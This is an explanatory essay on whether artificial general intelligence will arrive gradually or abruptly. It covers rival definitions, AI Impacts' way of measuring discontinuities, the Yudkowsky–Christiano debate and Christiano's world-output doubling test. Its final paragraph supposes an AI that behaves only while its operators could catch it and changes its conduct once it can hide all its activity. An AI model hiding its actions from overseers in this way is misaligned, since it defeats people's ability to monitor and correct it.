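# Will artificial general intelligence arrive gradually or all at once? The competing views, the economic steps each implies, and the milestones that would tell them apart

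## What "gradual" and "all at once" mean for general intelligence

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is artificial intelligence that can do most or all of the cognitive work people can do. Researchers disagree about whether it exists yet, and those who expect it soon disagree about how it will arrive. Some think a machine either has general intelligence or lacks it, so the economy will look unremarkable in the years before AGI. Others think generality comes by degrees, and that partly general machines will remake much of the economy before a fully general one appears. The answer matters to anyone planning for AGI, because signs of its approach should appear in company accounts and employment figures years ahead if generality comes by degrees, but may not appear at all if it comes all at once.

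### Narrow, partly general and general

A narrow AI handles one kind of task. The best chess engines beat every human at chess but cannot draft a letter. How many kinds of task a system can handle is separate from how well it does them. Musser explained this distinction in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (September 2026) using the examples of a pocket calculator, which is superhuman but narrow, and the first large language models (systems that learn to predict the next word of a text), which were general but barely articulate.

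Current systems have partial generality, meaning they are competent at many kinds of task but have gaps that a person of similar overall ability would not have. This unevenness is usually called jaggedness. For example, a programmer who learns on Monday what a customer wants will still know it on Friday, but AI models do not automatically update what they know in this way. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, listed continuous learning, memory and reliable reasoning among the unsolved problems in an April 2026 interview, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*.

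### The date of arrival depends on the definition

OpenAI's 2018 charter sets an economic test for AGI: "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The test is based on something measurable, but *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the think tank RAND, notes that it leaves open which work counts and how much of it "most" is. *Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) argues that economic value appears only once somebody deploys the system, so a machine fully able to do the work could fail the test for legal or social reasons. The paper treats the potential to do the work as enough.

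*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) draws on psychology to define AGI as an AI that matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It divides cognition into ten abilities, including reasoning, long-term memory storage, visual processing and speed, based on Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities developed from a century of test results. Each ability is worth a tenth of the total score, and AGI requires 100 percent (GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57 percent). Under this scoring, AGI arrives only when the weakest ability reaches full marks. A system with full marks on nine abilities but no lasting memory would score 90 percent and would not qualify, however much money it earned. Hendrycks and colleagues accept this because they are defining human-level AI, which they distinguish from "economy-level" AI, and they do not offer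 the score as a direct predictor of automation.

Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, uses a scale with a lower first step, minimal AGI, which can do the cognitive tasks a typical person can do. Full AGI covers the whole human range, including creating new scientific theories and symphonies, and superintelligence goes beyond it. The Decoder reported that Legg expects full AGI three to six years after minimal AGI, so his forecast has two arrival dates, depending on which level counts as AGI.

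*Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026) defines minimal AGI formally in an economic model. Its example economy has fourteen people and two skills, coding and writing. Six coders score 9 at coding and 1 at writing, six writers score the reverse, and two coordinators score 1 at both but help others work together. Competence is the harmonic mean of the two skills, which a low score in either pulls down sharply. A coder alone has a competence of 1.8, and the average across all fourteen people is about 1.69. A minimal AGI must match or exceed that average and the human average for coordination. Upper limits on skill and coordination distinguish it from the stronger kinds of AI in the model. An AI that scored 2 at both skills would pass on competence, but it would be less competent than a coder and a writer working together, who average 5 on each skill and so have a competence of 5.

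Morris and colleagues proposed levels of general intelligence rather than a single threshold, with performance and generality graded separately. Their ratings of actual systems date from 2023 and are now outdated, but the scale is still in use.

| Level | Performance | Narrow example | General example in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | SHRDLU, a language program from about 1970 | ChatGPT |
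| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | None |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | None |
| 4. Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | AlphaGo | None |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold | None |

To earn a general rating, a system must reach the stated performance on most cognitive tasks, including learning new skills, though it may do far better on a few. Morris and colleagues also placed other people's definitions on the scale, and these fell at widely different levels. Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig, who argued in 2023 that language models were already AGI, were describing Level 1. Legg's older definition, the ability to do the cognitive tasks people can typically do, fits Level 2. The definition in OpenAI's charter fits Level 4.

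Forecasts depend heavily on how the question is worded. Sarma and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of AI researchers in which the median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, while the median date for the full automation of labor, a similar milestone, was 69 years later, in 2116. Both dates now look late beside more recent forecasts. There is still confusion about what counts as AGI. In September 2026, when OpenAI suggested that AGI might have arrived with its model GPT-6 Astra, Legg called such declarations premature, according to CNA's *DeepMind co-founder warns AI capabilities must not outrun safety controls, FT reports*. Agüera y Arcas told Musser that AGI had come years earlier, with language.

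### Ability, use and output

Forecasters who share a definition may still be predicting different events. Sarma and colleagues distinguish three: when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it; when it reaches widely used products; and when it measurably affects productivity, jobs or national security.

The curves can be decades apart. When American factories electrified, productivity gains across the sector came two to four decades after the first installations. Software spreads faster. ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of its launch in 2022, but opening an account does little by itself to change how a firm works. An AI researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 could therefore both be right.

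A jump in one curve also need not show up in the others. If a developer finishes a powerful model, keeps it in-house for six months and then opens it to everyone, use jumps on a day when ability has not changed. Ability can also jump inside a laboratory while output barely moves. And smooth progress in ability might produce a sudden benefit, as when boats improve a little each year until they can reach the next island.

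The boat comes from *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, a review of the arguments by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the history of technology for clues about AI. The group doubts that such payoffs are common. Suppose guns became a hundred times more useful once their bullets passed 500 meters per second. Gunmakers would then spend up to nearly a hundred times as much to reach that speed, so bullet speed would jump without a similar jump in value for money. Nuclear weapons may be a real case. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) estimates that they brought about seven thousand years of progress in energy released per unit of weight, but finds no clear gain in cost-effectiveness, though the evidence is weak.

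The gun argument depends on the unstated assumption that builders can see the threshold coming. If nobody knows which improvement will pay off, nobody bids up its cost beforehand, and whoever finds it by chance keeps the windfall. It is far from obvious whether AI developers can foresee their own thresholds.

### Measuring a jump

AI Impacts also supplies the standard way to say how big a jump is. A discontinuity is a single advance that pushes some measure well above its past trend, and its size is the number of years the old trend would have needed to produce the same gain. Time that has passed since the last record does not count, so AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* subtracts it. For a measure that doubles every $T$ years, an advance from $x_0$ to $x_1$ that comes $t$ years after the previous record has the size

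$$D = T \log_2 (x_1/x_0) - t.$$

If a measure doubles every year and a new system beats the record sixteenfold, the gain is four doublings, or four years of progress. If the old record had only just been set, the discontinuity is four years. If it had stood for a year, the trend already predicted one doubling, so the discontinuity is three years. If it had stood for four years, the new system is on schedule and there is no discontinuity.

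AI Impacts calls a discontinuity substantial if it delivers at least ten years of progress at the previous rate all at once, and large if it delivers at least a hundred. These thresholds are hard to reach in a fast-moving field. Ten years of progress is a 1,024-fold gain on a measure that doubles yearly, and about a millionfold gain on one that doubles every six months. The sixteenfold leap would not qualify as substantial, though it could easily surprise a whole industry. AI could therefore have had no substantial discontinuities and still have produced some very unpleasant surprises.

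The result also depends on the trend an analyst draws through the earlier data. AI Impacts calculated that the steamship Great Eastern was about 400 years ahead of its time in size if ships had been growing exponentially, but only 11 to 13 years ahead if their growth rate had been rising. The same choice arises with AI. People who expect AI to speed up its own development expect a trend that bends upward, and a very steep year may still fit that trend.

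The choice of measure matters just as much. Every invention goes from zero copies to one on a particular day, so counting the AGIs in the world would make any arrival look sudden. AI Impacts excludes such cases. A substantive prediction that AGI will arrive all at once has to name a broader measure with past values to compare against, such as the share of paid tasks that machines can do or the profit they can make from a given budget.

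Gradual progress can still be fast. A measure that doubles every month grows 4,096-fold in a year without any discontinuity. By contrast, if a measure improves by 1 percent a year, a ten-year discontinuity (a sudden jump equal to ten years of progress at that rate) improves it by only about 10 percent. In the best-known case for a gradual takeoff (the period in which AI goes from a small influence on the world to a dominant one), world output doubles within four years before it first doubles within one. At recent growth rates, a doubling takes more than twenty years.

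### A short history of the dispute

The idea of an abrupt arrival is older than the term AGI. In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good pointed out that designing machines is intellectual work. A machine that surpassed everyone at all such work could therefore design better machines than people can, and those machines could design better ones still. Good called the result an intelligence explosion. He started from a machine that already surpasses everyone, while most of the later dispute is about the years before such a machine exists.

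Robin Hanson, an economist, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, debated how machine intelligence would grow in 2008 on Hanson's blog, Overcoming Bias. Yudkowsky thought a single project's system might pass a critical threshold and then improve itself so fast that it left the rest of the world behind. Hanson expected many firms to make modest improvements, buy and copy them from one another, and so advance more or less together. The philosopher Nick Bostrom brought the question to a wider audience in *Superintelligence* (2014), which classified takeoffs by the time between human-level and superintelligent machines, with a fast one lasting minutes to days and a slow one decades to centuries.

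Paul Christiano's 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds* measured takeoff by the world's economic output, whereas Bostrom had measured it by the ability of the machines. Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, agreed with Yudkowsky that progress would be explosive by the time AI matched people in every area. Unlike Yudkowsky, he expected somewhat weaker systems to have sped up the economy before then. In late 2021 the two argued the matter at length in writing and spent much of the exchange looking for near-term events on which they would bet differently, but found few.

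### The competing views

Four positions dominate the discussion today. On the threshold view, general intelligence is a property a machine either has or lacks, and AI has little economic effect until some machine has it. Christiano and others think generality comes by degrees and that weaker systems will transform the economy before AGI exists. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, among others, see no threshold, only many separate skills that firms and households adopt slowly. Others expect steady progress until AI can automate AI research, and abrupt change after that.

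## The view that general intelligence is a threshold

On the threshold view, a system that almost has general intelligence is little better than one that is nowhere near it, so nobody can earn much from a system that falls just short. Some who hold this view think general intelligence needs many parts that do little until all of them are in place, while others think it is a single way of reasoning that a mind has or lacks. Many cite the evolution of humans from apes as an example of a jump to general intelligence. A more recent argument is that today's AI is the wrong kind, and that the right kind will go from obscurity to superintelligence within about two years.

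### Parts that do little until all are present

AI researchers have never agreed on what it would mean to be halfway to AGI. In *Why is evaluating partial progress toward human-level AGI so hard?*, Ben Goertzel and Jared Wigmore (2011) offered an explanation based on their work on OpenCog, an attempt to build an AGI from cooperating parts. It is easy to think of tests for a finished AGI, such as sending a robot to college and grading it like any other student, but researchers disagree about tests of partial progress. One proposed test was to have a robot walk into an average American house and work out how to make coffee. Some researchers thought only a system far along the path to AGI could do this, while others expected somebody to pass the test with a narrow system built for the purpose. Goertzel (2014), in *Artificial General Intelligence*, a survey of the field, still found measures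 of partial progress controversial.

The explanation starts from cognitive synergy, the hypothesis that human-level intelligence depends on several components working together. If there are ten, a system with all ten is an AGI, one with eight is badly impaired, and one with six can hardly do anything. Goertzel and Wigmore then add a stronger assumption, that for any given task some much simpler system does better than those six components. They call the result tricky cognitive synergy. It could be true if a component that has to work with many others is harder to build than one that works alone, which matched their experience with OpenCog. A half-built AGI would then do worse than a narrow program on any intermediate test. They were writing about tests, but it would presumably lose in the market too, and a company with six of the ten components would have almost nothing to sell.

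Goertzel and Wigmore admitted that they had proved nothing and that no theorist had a list of ten necessary parts. They also allowed that the ingredients might vary by degree, which would make the prediction milder. Suppose a system's ability is the product of its ten components' quality scores, each from 0 to 1. If every component scores 0.5, the product is about 0.001. At 0.8 it is about 0.11, and at 0.9 about 0.35. Most of the gain comes late, but developers could still sell systems a tenth or a third as good as the finished one.

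Evidence from the human brain only partly supports this view. Goertzel and Wigmore remark that two thirds of a human brain may not be much use, and a reader who assessed people with brain injuries agreed that planning needs many mental processes working together. But the same reader described those processes as separable, so an injury can remove one and leave others intact.

Another reader suggested testing AGI on a large battery of tasks, since being general means doing well at many. Goertzel objected that the ranking would then depend on how much each task counts. That objection is fair for any such score, but buyers face a simpler choice. A firm with a thousand different jobs can buy a thousand narrow programs or one broad system that is second best at all of them. The broad system may well be the better deal, and large language models have found customers this way.

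### A property a mind has or lacks

In *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment* (2023), Thane Ruthenis argued that a system either is an AGI or is not, with nothing in between, and that only an AGI can transform the world.

This view is modeled on Turing-completeness, a concept from computer science. A system is Turing-complete if it can carry out any computation that any computer can, given enough time and memory. A system that falls just short cannot do some computations, however fast it runs. Ruthenis thinks human thought has crossed a similar line, because people can imagine any mathematical object and can bundle a complicated system into a simpler one with its own rules, as when a chess player sees a strategy where a beginner sees a string of moves. On this view, if mathematics can describe everything in the world, people can in principle understand all of it. Working memory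 limits how much they can think about at once, but pen and paper help them work around that limit.

Ruthenis then argues that any capable mind needs this ability. A mind is smaller than the world it lives in, so it has to work with compressed descriptions of it, and it cannot know in advance what form the next one will take. The rules of particle physics, for example, don't help with geopolitics. A mind that can handle only familiar kinds of description will eventually meet a problem it can't solve.

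Ruthenis thinks all useful creative work depends on this one ability, so no AI could make original contributions to science without being an AGI. On this view, AI before AGI can produce variations on what people have already made, but it won't produce a technology or business that upends the economy.

One reader replied that Turing completeness is an extremely low bar. Computer scientists have found it in a machine with a single instruction and in Rule 110, a short rule for updating a row of black and white cells. If general intelligence is similar, neural networks may have crossed the threshold by 1995, and all progress since then has been a matter of degree. When the reader asked what the world would look like if no threshold existed, Ruthenis answered that people would find animals baffling. Octopuses, for instance, would often do things that worked but that no human could explain. In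 fact, people can usually figure out what an animal is trying to do. This is some evidence that human thought is general, but the economic prediction also depends on AI not having crossed the threshold yet, which this evidence does not show.

Ruthenis concedes that an AI might have general intelligence for a while before it showed. Modern humans hunted and gathered for thousands of years before they built cities, and a new AGI might likewise rely mostly on learned habits at first and look like any other AI. But Ruthenis expects this period to be short or absent, because developers already train their models with far more computing power than a minimal AGI would need. The first AGI might therefore become superhuman within a few steps of a single training run.

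### From chimpanzees to humans

Evolution may have crossed such a threshold once. In his written debate with Christiano (2021), Yudkowsky relied heavily on the gap between chimpanzees and people. The two lineages separated about seven million years ago, and natural selection adds genes slowly, so the difference in brain design must be fairly small. Selection favored human ancestors who could chip handaxes and outwit one another. The same brains later enabled people to build nuclear power plants, although selection had never favored skill in metallurgy or nuclear physics. Yudkowsky concludes that small changes to a mind can sometimes improve ability at a huge range of tasks at once, and that AI developers could stumble on such a change too.

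Yudkowsky and Nate Soares restated the case in *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They point out that human brains have no special engineering module and that the main visible difference from chimpanzee brains is size, with human brains three or four times larger. AI models can grow that much very quickly. They estimate that models grew about a thousandfold between GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-4 in 2023, which is about five successive quadruplings. Models improved a great deal over that period, but no single quadrupling produced a change comparable to the difference between chimpanzees and humans.

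Yudkowsky argues that an AI with 95 percent of the necessary technology may not have even 10 percent of the effect. Similarly, chimpanzees have not flown a tenth of the way to the Moon, and a year before Bitcoin, no cryptocurrency handled a tenth as many transactions. He therefore expects ordinary economic growth until a superintelligence that does not share human goals kills everyone: "growth stays at 5%/year and then everybody falls over dead in 3 seconds". He allows that some companies could make a lot of money before then, for example by selling a superhuman translator for six months.

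This prediction also rests on Yudkowsky's view that regulation and slow institutions will keep even very good AI from raising output much, which has little to do with thresholds. By 2021 scientists could design a vaccine in a day, and nearly all the remaining delay was bureaucratic. Building more houses would make countries richer, but it is often illegal, and AIs would face the same laws. If he is right, growth would stay ordinary even if AI improved smoothly, so ordinary growth is weak evidence for a threshold.

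Christiano replied that chimpanzees are bad at engineering because evolution never selected them for it, so a small change could make a large difference once selection began to favor the relevant abilities. Scott Alexander (2022), in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, compares this to a company that designs brilliant products for years but forgets to set up a sales department. When it sets one up, sales go from almost nothing to millions overnight. AI companies are unlikely to make this mistake, because they look for usefulness at every step. If generality is useful, they will build it in as soon as they can, while their systems are still weak.

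Yudkowsky found it plausible that the first general systems would be cruder than a human brain, but did not think this would delay the danger for long. Somebody could give the crude system a hundred times more computing power, and nothing guarantees that it would then take five years to become dangerous. Yudkowsky also complained that Christiano had only explained away the one known case, human evolution. He argued that we can't infer what curve AI will follow from the fact that evolution was selecting for other things.

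AI Impacts suggests that humans may owe their success mainly to language and the sharing of discoveries, which let each generation build on the last, rather than to a leap in individual brains. AI models learn from human writing from the start, so they may already have this benefit. For this reason, Yudkowsky and Soares accept that language and science might not act as thresholds for AI, though they think something else could.

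The chimpanzee case shows that a small change in design can have enormous effects when nobody has been looking for such changes, but it is much weaker evidence of how often this happens when thousands of engineers are looking. After reviewing the whole exchange, Alexander thought the example should not carry much weight.

### A learning method nobody has found yet

Steven Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 1*, accepts that language models are impressive but thinks they will never become superintelligent. Byrnes, who works on the safety of brain-like AI, expects AGI to come from a different learning method and takes the human cortex as proof that one exists. The cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, has about 100 million repeating units, each with roughly six layers of cells. In Byrnes's view, it is one general-purpose learning system that starts out almost blank. Byrnes argues that its learning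 method cannot be very complicated because the plan for it fits in the fairly small human genome. Yet neuroscientists have dozens of conflicting theories about how the cortex works, and none has produced a program of much practical use.

Byrnes thinks language models get nearly all their power by imitating human text. This makes them useful quickly, but makes it hard for them to go far beyond what people already know. He thinks a brain-like AI would develop more like AlphaZero, a 2017 DeepMind program that taught itself chess and Go from scratch. It took a lot of work to reach the level of a skilled human, and very little more to go far past it. A brain-like AI would therefore be worse than a language model at almost everything until shortly before it surpassed all humans.

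Byrnes guesses that getting from a system that seems irrelevant to a superintelligent one would take 0 to 30 person-years of research and at most about two calendar years. In *AI 2027*, a scenario in which language models lead to superintelligence, the same step takes millions of person-years. Byrnes also thinks a single consumer graphics chip might be enough to train a human-level system, and does not think the system would need to improve itself to become superintelligent this fast.

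Before that, language models would keep getting better and cheaper, and people would take them for granted as they do cell phones. Byrnes's version of the threshold view therefore allows for a large AI industry. The new kind of AI, however, would have few customers, except perhaps in robotics. It would need so little computing power that its developers would feel no pressure to earn revenue, and engineers could do more good by improving it than by preparing it for sale. Byrnes expects no four-year doubling of the world economy beforehand.

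One objection is that with so much money at stake, somebody would have found such a method by now. Byrnes agrees that overdue breakthroughs are rare in profitable fields but gives examples, including Bitcoin and wheels on suitcases. AI Impacts is not persuaded by the general argument that intelligence might be one simple discovery, because people have discovered many simple things and few of them caused a large jump. The group would change its mind given both strong reason to think intelligence is unusually simple and evidence that very simple inventions tend to cause jumps.

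Christiano's reasoning also suggests that developers could sell a brain-like AI before it reached human level, by using its other advantages to make up for its weaknesses. Byrnes lists several such advantages, including running faster, growing larger and copying itself. He answers that a slow takeoff needs some ingredient that is slow to improve, and that he cannot think of one. That is a reasonable challenge, but his failure to think of one is weak evidence because nobody has built such an AI.

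Some people who replied to *Foom and Doom 1* on the forum LessWrong doubted the premise about the brain. One, who had built models of a deeper brain region, thought the cortex does roughly what language models already do, and that AGI would be a language model with some extra parts. Another noted that several rival designs match the transformer (the design behind today's language models) without clearly beating it, which suggests that the gains come mostly from scale. A third person replied to this that all of these designs may share the same limit.

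Even if Byrnes is right that a new method will replace language models, the switch need not look abrupt. In a discussion of Ruthenis's *A Bear Case* (2025), one reader pointed out that the first cars were only a little better than horses, and that early refrigerators competed with ice shipped from Maine. Ruthenis guessed that this happens because a new technology starts out poor and reaches the market once its inventors have made it barely better than the old one. Alexander's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026) similarly predicts that if language models stall, companies will try the alternatives they already have until one works, and progress will continue from where it left off at about the same rate.

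Alexander also notes that the big companies could give a promising new method enormous computing power almost at once. The transformer took five years to get from invention to ChatGPT, mostly because developers had to scale it up, and that work is now done. This supports Byrnes, since a method that skipped those five years would have much less time to appear in mediocre commercial versions.

### Whether AGI is more likely to jump than other technologies

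Most inventions improve on their predecessors by small steps, so someone who expects a jump at AGI needs a reason to think AGI is different. AI Impacts reviewed the reasons people had given by 2018, including the arguments from evolution and simplicity and several about the economy.

Copying software makes an existing jump in capability bigger but doesn't create one. This weakens one argument for a sudden arrival, which is that a developer with a single AGI can copy it onto a million computers. All software can be copied this way, and a new audio player does not transform the world when people install it, because each copy replaces a player that was only slightly worse.

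Another argument is that AI might be worth little until it is slightly better than people, and then worth a great deal. AI Impacts replies that people's skills and the tasks they perform both vary widely, so AI would overtake people gradually.

A third argument applies well to jagged systems. To replace a person completely, a machine has to be good enough at what it does worst, and by then it may be far better than people at everything else. A self-driving car that is safe enough to license, for instance, might be much better than any driver at noticing bicycles. AI Impacts answers that people usually use machines for the parts they do well long before handing over the whole job, as drivers did with navigation. It admits that this does not always work, since a computer may think much faster than a driver but cannot make the driver think faster.

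AI Impacts reviewed the arguments for a large discontinuity and found none sufficient to expect one, but called the question open. The review gives good reasons not to assume a jump by default, which leaves the burden of proof on those who predict one. But most of its counterarguments are analogies with other technologies, so they do little to persuade anyone who already thinks intelligence is unlike other technologies.

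### The systems that seem to be in between

The simplest objection to treating general intelligence as a yes-or-no property is that today's AI already seems partly general. Its abilities in mathematics have advanced quickly. One person who replied to Byrnes reported that o3, an OpenAI model from 2025, got more than 95 percent of difficult proofs wrong. By February 2026, a challenge called First Proof was giving entrants a week to have their models solve ten research-level questions, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026).

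Ruthenis answers that jaggedness is not partial generality. People are also good in some fields and bad in others, but someone who can do one task can usually do a very similar one. A language model may be superb at a task and hopeless at a close variant of it. Ruthenis concludes that a model's abilities are limited to small, scattered groups of similar problems whose solutions were in its training data. If there are enough of these groups, it is easy to mistake them for general ability.

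Ruthenis's 2023 essay gives an example of how this might work. If you tell a language model that "vulpnftj" equals −1 and ask for 3 plus vulpnftj, it will answer 2, although it has almost certainly never seen that word used as a variable. Ruthenis thinks the model has a template for arithmetic with a blank where the variable goes. It also has more abstract templates for solving equations, and others for philosophy or literary criticism, and it can combine them in countless ways. On this account, the model cannot make a new kind of template, whereas a general intelligence can.

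Yudkowsky and Soares say instead that AI could have most of what it needs and still lack one ingredient, perhaps long-term memory or continuous learning, and that adding it would make everything else "click" into place. Ruthenis thinks current models contain no seed of generality, while Yudkowsky and Soares allow that they may contain nearly everything it requires. Both views are consistent with how AI looks now.

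Ruthenis's account is difficult to test because nobody can say which problems are close to the training data, and Ruthenis admits that people have a poor grasp of this. Whenever a model solves something new, a defender can say that the solution was close to the training data all along. This reply gets less convincing as the problems get harder. It would be difficult to argue, for example, that the solution to a famous open problem was close to something mathematicians had already written down.

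### What would count against a threshold

Smooth progress on tests would not refute the threshold view. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that the length of the tasks AI can complete has risen along a steady exponential curve, and they compare AI to a nuclear reaction. Adding uranium raises the number of new neutrons that each neutron produces quite smoothly, but the reaction dies out if that number is just below one and runs away if it is just above. Because they also say that nobody knows where the thresholds for AI are, no amount of progress without a jump can refute their view until AI has overtaken people at everything.

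In March 2025, Ruthenis predicted more firmly that language models would still be only tools in the 2030s, useful in their niches but unable to act as broad independent agents or replace top engineers. Ruthenis predicted that somebody would then find a different approach and that, by default, everyone would be dead within a year. Ruthenis also expected that giving models more time to reason would not lead to "math being solved", and wrote that if it did, the rest of the forecast might be wrong too. AI has not solved all of mathematics, but it has progressed rapidly there, which is the kind of evidence Ruthenis had in mind.

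Byrnes would be wrong if language models founded a company and grew it to $1 billion a year in revenue without human help, which Byrnes says they will never do. Byrnes would also be wrong if a new learning method succeeded slowly, for instance by spending five years as a mediocre product that firms bought anyway.

Yudkowsky's economic forecast would be wrong if world output doubled within four years while people were still in charge. The hypothesis of tricky cognitive synergy could be tested sooner, because developers are already trying to give their models the lasting memory they lack. If the other parts can't work together without memory, adding it should improve the models at nearly everything, including tasks that seem to have little to do with memory. If the models only get better at recalling earlier conversations, the parts depend on one another less than the hypothesis claims.

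## The view that weaker systems transform the economy first

If AI becomes general gradually, AGI will have predecessors that are nearly as capable, and companies will sell them. The economy should then change a great deal before AGI exists. Paul Christiano's version of this view is the best known, partly because it includes a testable forecast of world output.

### A slightly worse version comes first

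In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) argues that somebody will build a slightly worse version of AGI before anybody builds AGI itself, because it is easier to work out how to build a slightly worse version of a machine than the machine itself. He also argues that this weaker version would affect economic growth and military power almost as much as AGI would.

Both steps rely on competition. Many teams want to make AI as useful as possible, and they trade one good quality for another, such as breadth for speed. A broad system that runs too slowly will lose to narrow ones at first. As it gets faster, more customers will prefer it, and its makers will start selling it long before it is superhuman. Christiano thinks the jump from chimpanzees to humans is little evidence about AI because evolution was not driven by customer demand.

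Christiano expected AI that could make the world economy grow by about 50 percent a year to arrive years, rather than months or decades, before AI that could make it grow by 100 percent a year. Extremely powerful AI would therefore appear in a world where strange things were already happening and most people were probably alarmed.

Christiano says a slow takeoff means that AI has a larger effect on the world sooner. Yudkowsky objected that this is true only relative to the date of superintelligence. People who expect a slow takeoff usually expect superintelligence to come later, so in 2021 they were predicting that the largest effects were further away.

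The argument is weaker if the successful idea comes from an area where few people work. Few people were working on heavier-than-air flight when the Wright brothers took it up, although many were working on balloons and airships. Byrnes's undiscovered learning method would also come from such an area. A defender of Christiano can answer that any AGI has to be good at science, where many people already use AI, so a new method would have to compete with tools that work. But this supports Christiano only if the new method spends some time being roughly as good as those tools, which Byrnes doubts.

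### The doubling criterion

Christiano calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over a four-year period that ends before the first one-year doubling begins. If the one-year doubling comes without that earlier four-year doubling, the takeoff is fast. He also expects an eight-year doubling before a two-year doubling. To double in four years, output must grow by an average of about 19 percent a year, compared with the usual 3 percent or so.

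*Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (AI Impacts, 2020) identifies two historical precedents for a fast takeoff in this sense, both very old. World output appears to have doubled between 4000 and 3000 BC, although it had never before doubled in as little as 4,000 years. It also appears to have doubled between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the time farming began, with no sign that any earlier doubling took 24,000 years or less. AI Impacts estimated that a doubling would have taken about 45,000 years at the growth rate just before that period. The Industrial Revolution does not qualify, because slower doublings came before it.

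Both precedents rest on thin data. The estimates for early history combine guesses about population with the assumption that output per person hardly changed, so they are evidence about population growth. Christiano had believed his threshold had no historical precedent. When a reader told him about the search in 2021, he accepted that he had been wrong but suspected better data would make the early accelerations look gentler. He still described a one-year doubling with no four-year doubling before it as something like the agricultural revolution sped up 10,000 times.

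### Steady growth can fail the test

Total output includes everything people make without AI, so a new source of output can grow for years before it shows up. Suppose human output is constant at 1 and AI output is $A$. If AI is a perfect substitute for people, total output is $1 + A$. If AI output grows $g$-fold every year, total output a year later is $1 + gA$, and it has doubled if

$$1 + gA = 2(1 + A), \quad \text{so} \quad A = \frac{1}{g-2}.$$

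The first one-year doubling therefore starts when AI output reaches $1/(g-2)$ of human output. (If AI output only doubles each year, or grows more slowly than that, total output never doubles within a year.)

| Yearly growth of AI output | AI output as a share of human output when the first one-year doubling starts | Growth of total output over the previous four years |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 200% | 2.85-fold |
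| 3-fold | 100% | 1.98-fold |
| 4-fold | 50% | 1.50-fold |
| 10-fold | 12.5% | 1.13-fold |

If AI output triples every year, total output has already almost doubled when the first one-year doubling starts. If human output also grows by 3 percent a year, total output more than doubles over the four years, so the takeoff counts as slow. If AI output instead grows tenfold every year, total output has risen by only an eighth, so the takeoff counts as fast, even though AI output has grown at a constant exponential rate without a jump. If human output were $100 trillion, AI output would have grown from $12.5 billion to $12.5 trillion in the preceding three years. People tracking AI sales would have seen the takeoff coming, even though world output would have given very little warning.

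A reader suggested to Christiano that a gradual takeoff might still look sudden in output. Christiano agreed that, under perfect substitution, this depends on whether AI output grows by more or less than about threefold a year, and he thought it was already growing faster than that. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* compares this kind of progress to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but steep.

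So far, though, people and AI are far from perfect substitutes. They are complements, meaning that a programmer with an AI assistant gets more done than the two would separately. One simple formula with this property makes total output

$$1 + A + 2\sqrt{A},$$

where $A$ is now what AI would produce alone and the last term is the gain from working together. That gain is large even when there is little AI. If AI alone could produce 1 percent of what people produce, adding it would raise total output by 21 percent. Early growth is therefore much stronger. With AI growing threefold a year, total output now quadruples in the four years before the first one-year doubling. With tenfold growth it rises by about 52 percent, which is still too little to pass, but the dividing line between slow and fast moves from about threefold growth to about 5.6-fold.

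The formula is only an illustration, but it shows why Christiano thinks even modest complementarity would slow a takeoff significantly. One source of complementarity is that people and AI handle tasks of different lengths well, and he put the chance that this alone would make the takeoff clearly slow at perhaps 30 percent. A critic replied that complementarity is too weak to matter, because any part of a job that still needs a person limits how much AI can speed up the rest. If that limit is tight, output could stay low until AI takes over the last human task and then rise abruptly, so stronger complementarity does not always mean a slower takeoff.

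The result also depends on how statisticians value what AI makes. Suppose they measure output by the cost of a fixed basket of goods, and AI makes half the basket ten times cheaper. The whole basket then costs 55 percent of what it did. If AI makes the same half 10,000 times cheaper, the basket costs about 50 percent. Measured output would be nearly the same in both cases, although the second world would be far stranger than the first. A similar problem arises if AI companies use most of their AI for their own research, because nobody knows what that research is worth until later. Christiano thought the takeoff would count as slow under some reasonable measures and fast under others.

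Christiano thought the most important number was how much general AI would earn before it transformed the world. If it earned tens of trillions of dollars, a slow takeoff by his criterion would be very likely. If it earned only tens or hundreds of billions, whether takeoff counted as slow would depend heavily on how one valued speculative investments in AGI. He found the larger figure easy to imagine, because one could list enough uses to reach trillions, and current growth would reach that level if it continued for five to ten years.

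### Smooth in hindsight

Yudkowsky argued in 2021 that however abruptly powerful AI arrives, people will be able to look back and find weaker systems that led up to it, but he doubts that those systems will matter. An hour before physicists in Chicago started the first self-sustaining nuclear reaction, their pile was almost critical but useless as a source of power. The Wright brothers built prototypes before the Flyer, but these were not just slightly slower airplanes. His example from AI history was AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, which added little to existing AI technology but broke the trend in how well computers played Go.

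Some uses of intelligence also have thresholds. An AI that could hide only 95 percent of its activity from the people running it would have good reason to behave, since they would probably catch it if it didn't. Once it was sure it could hide everything, it would no longer have that reason, and its behavior could change overnight even if its abilities had grown smoothly.

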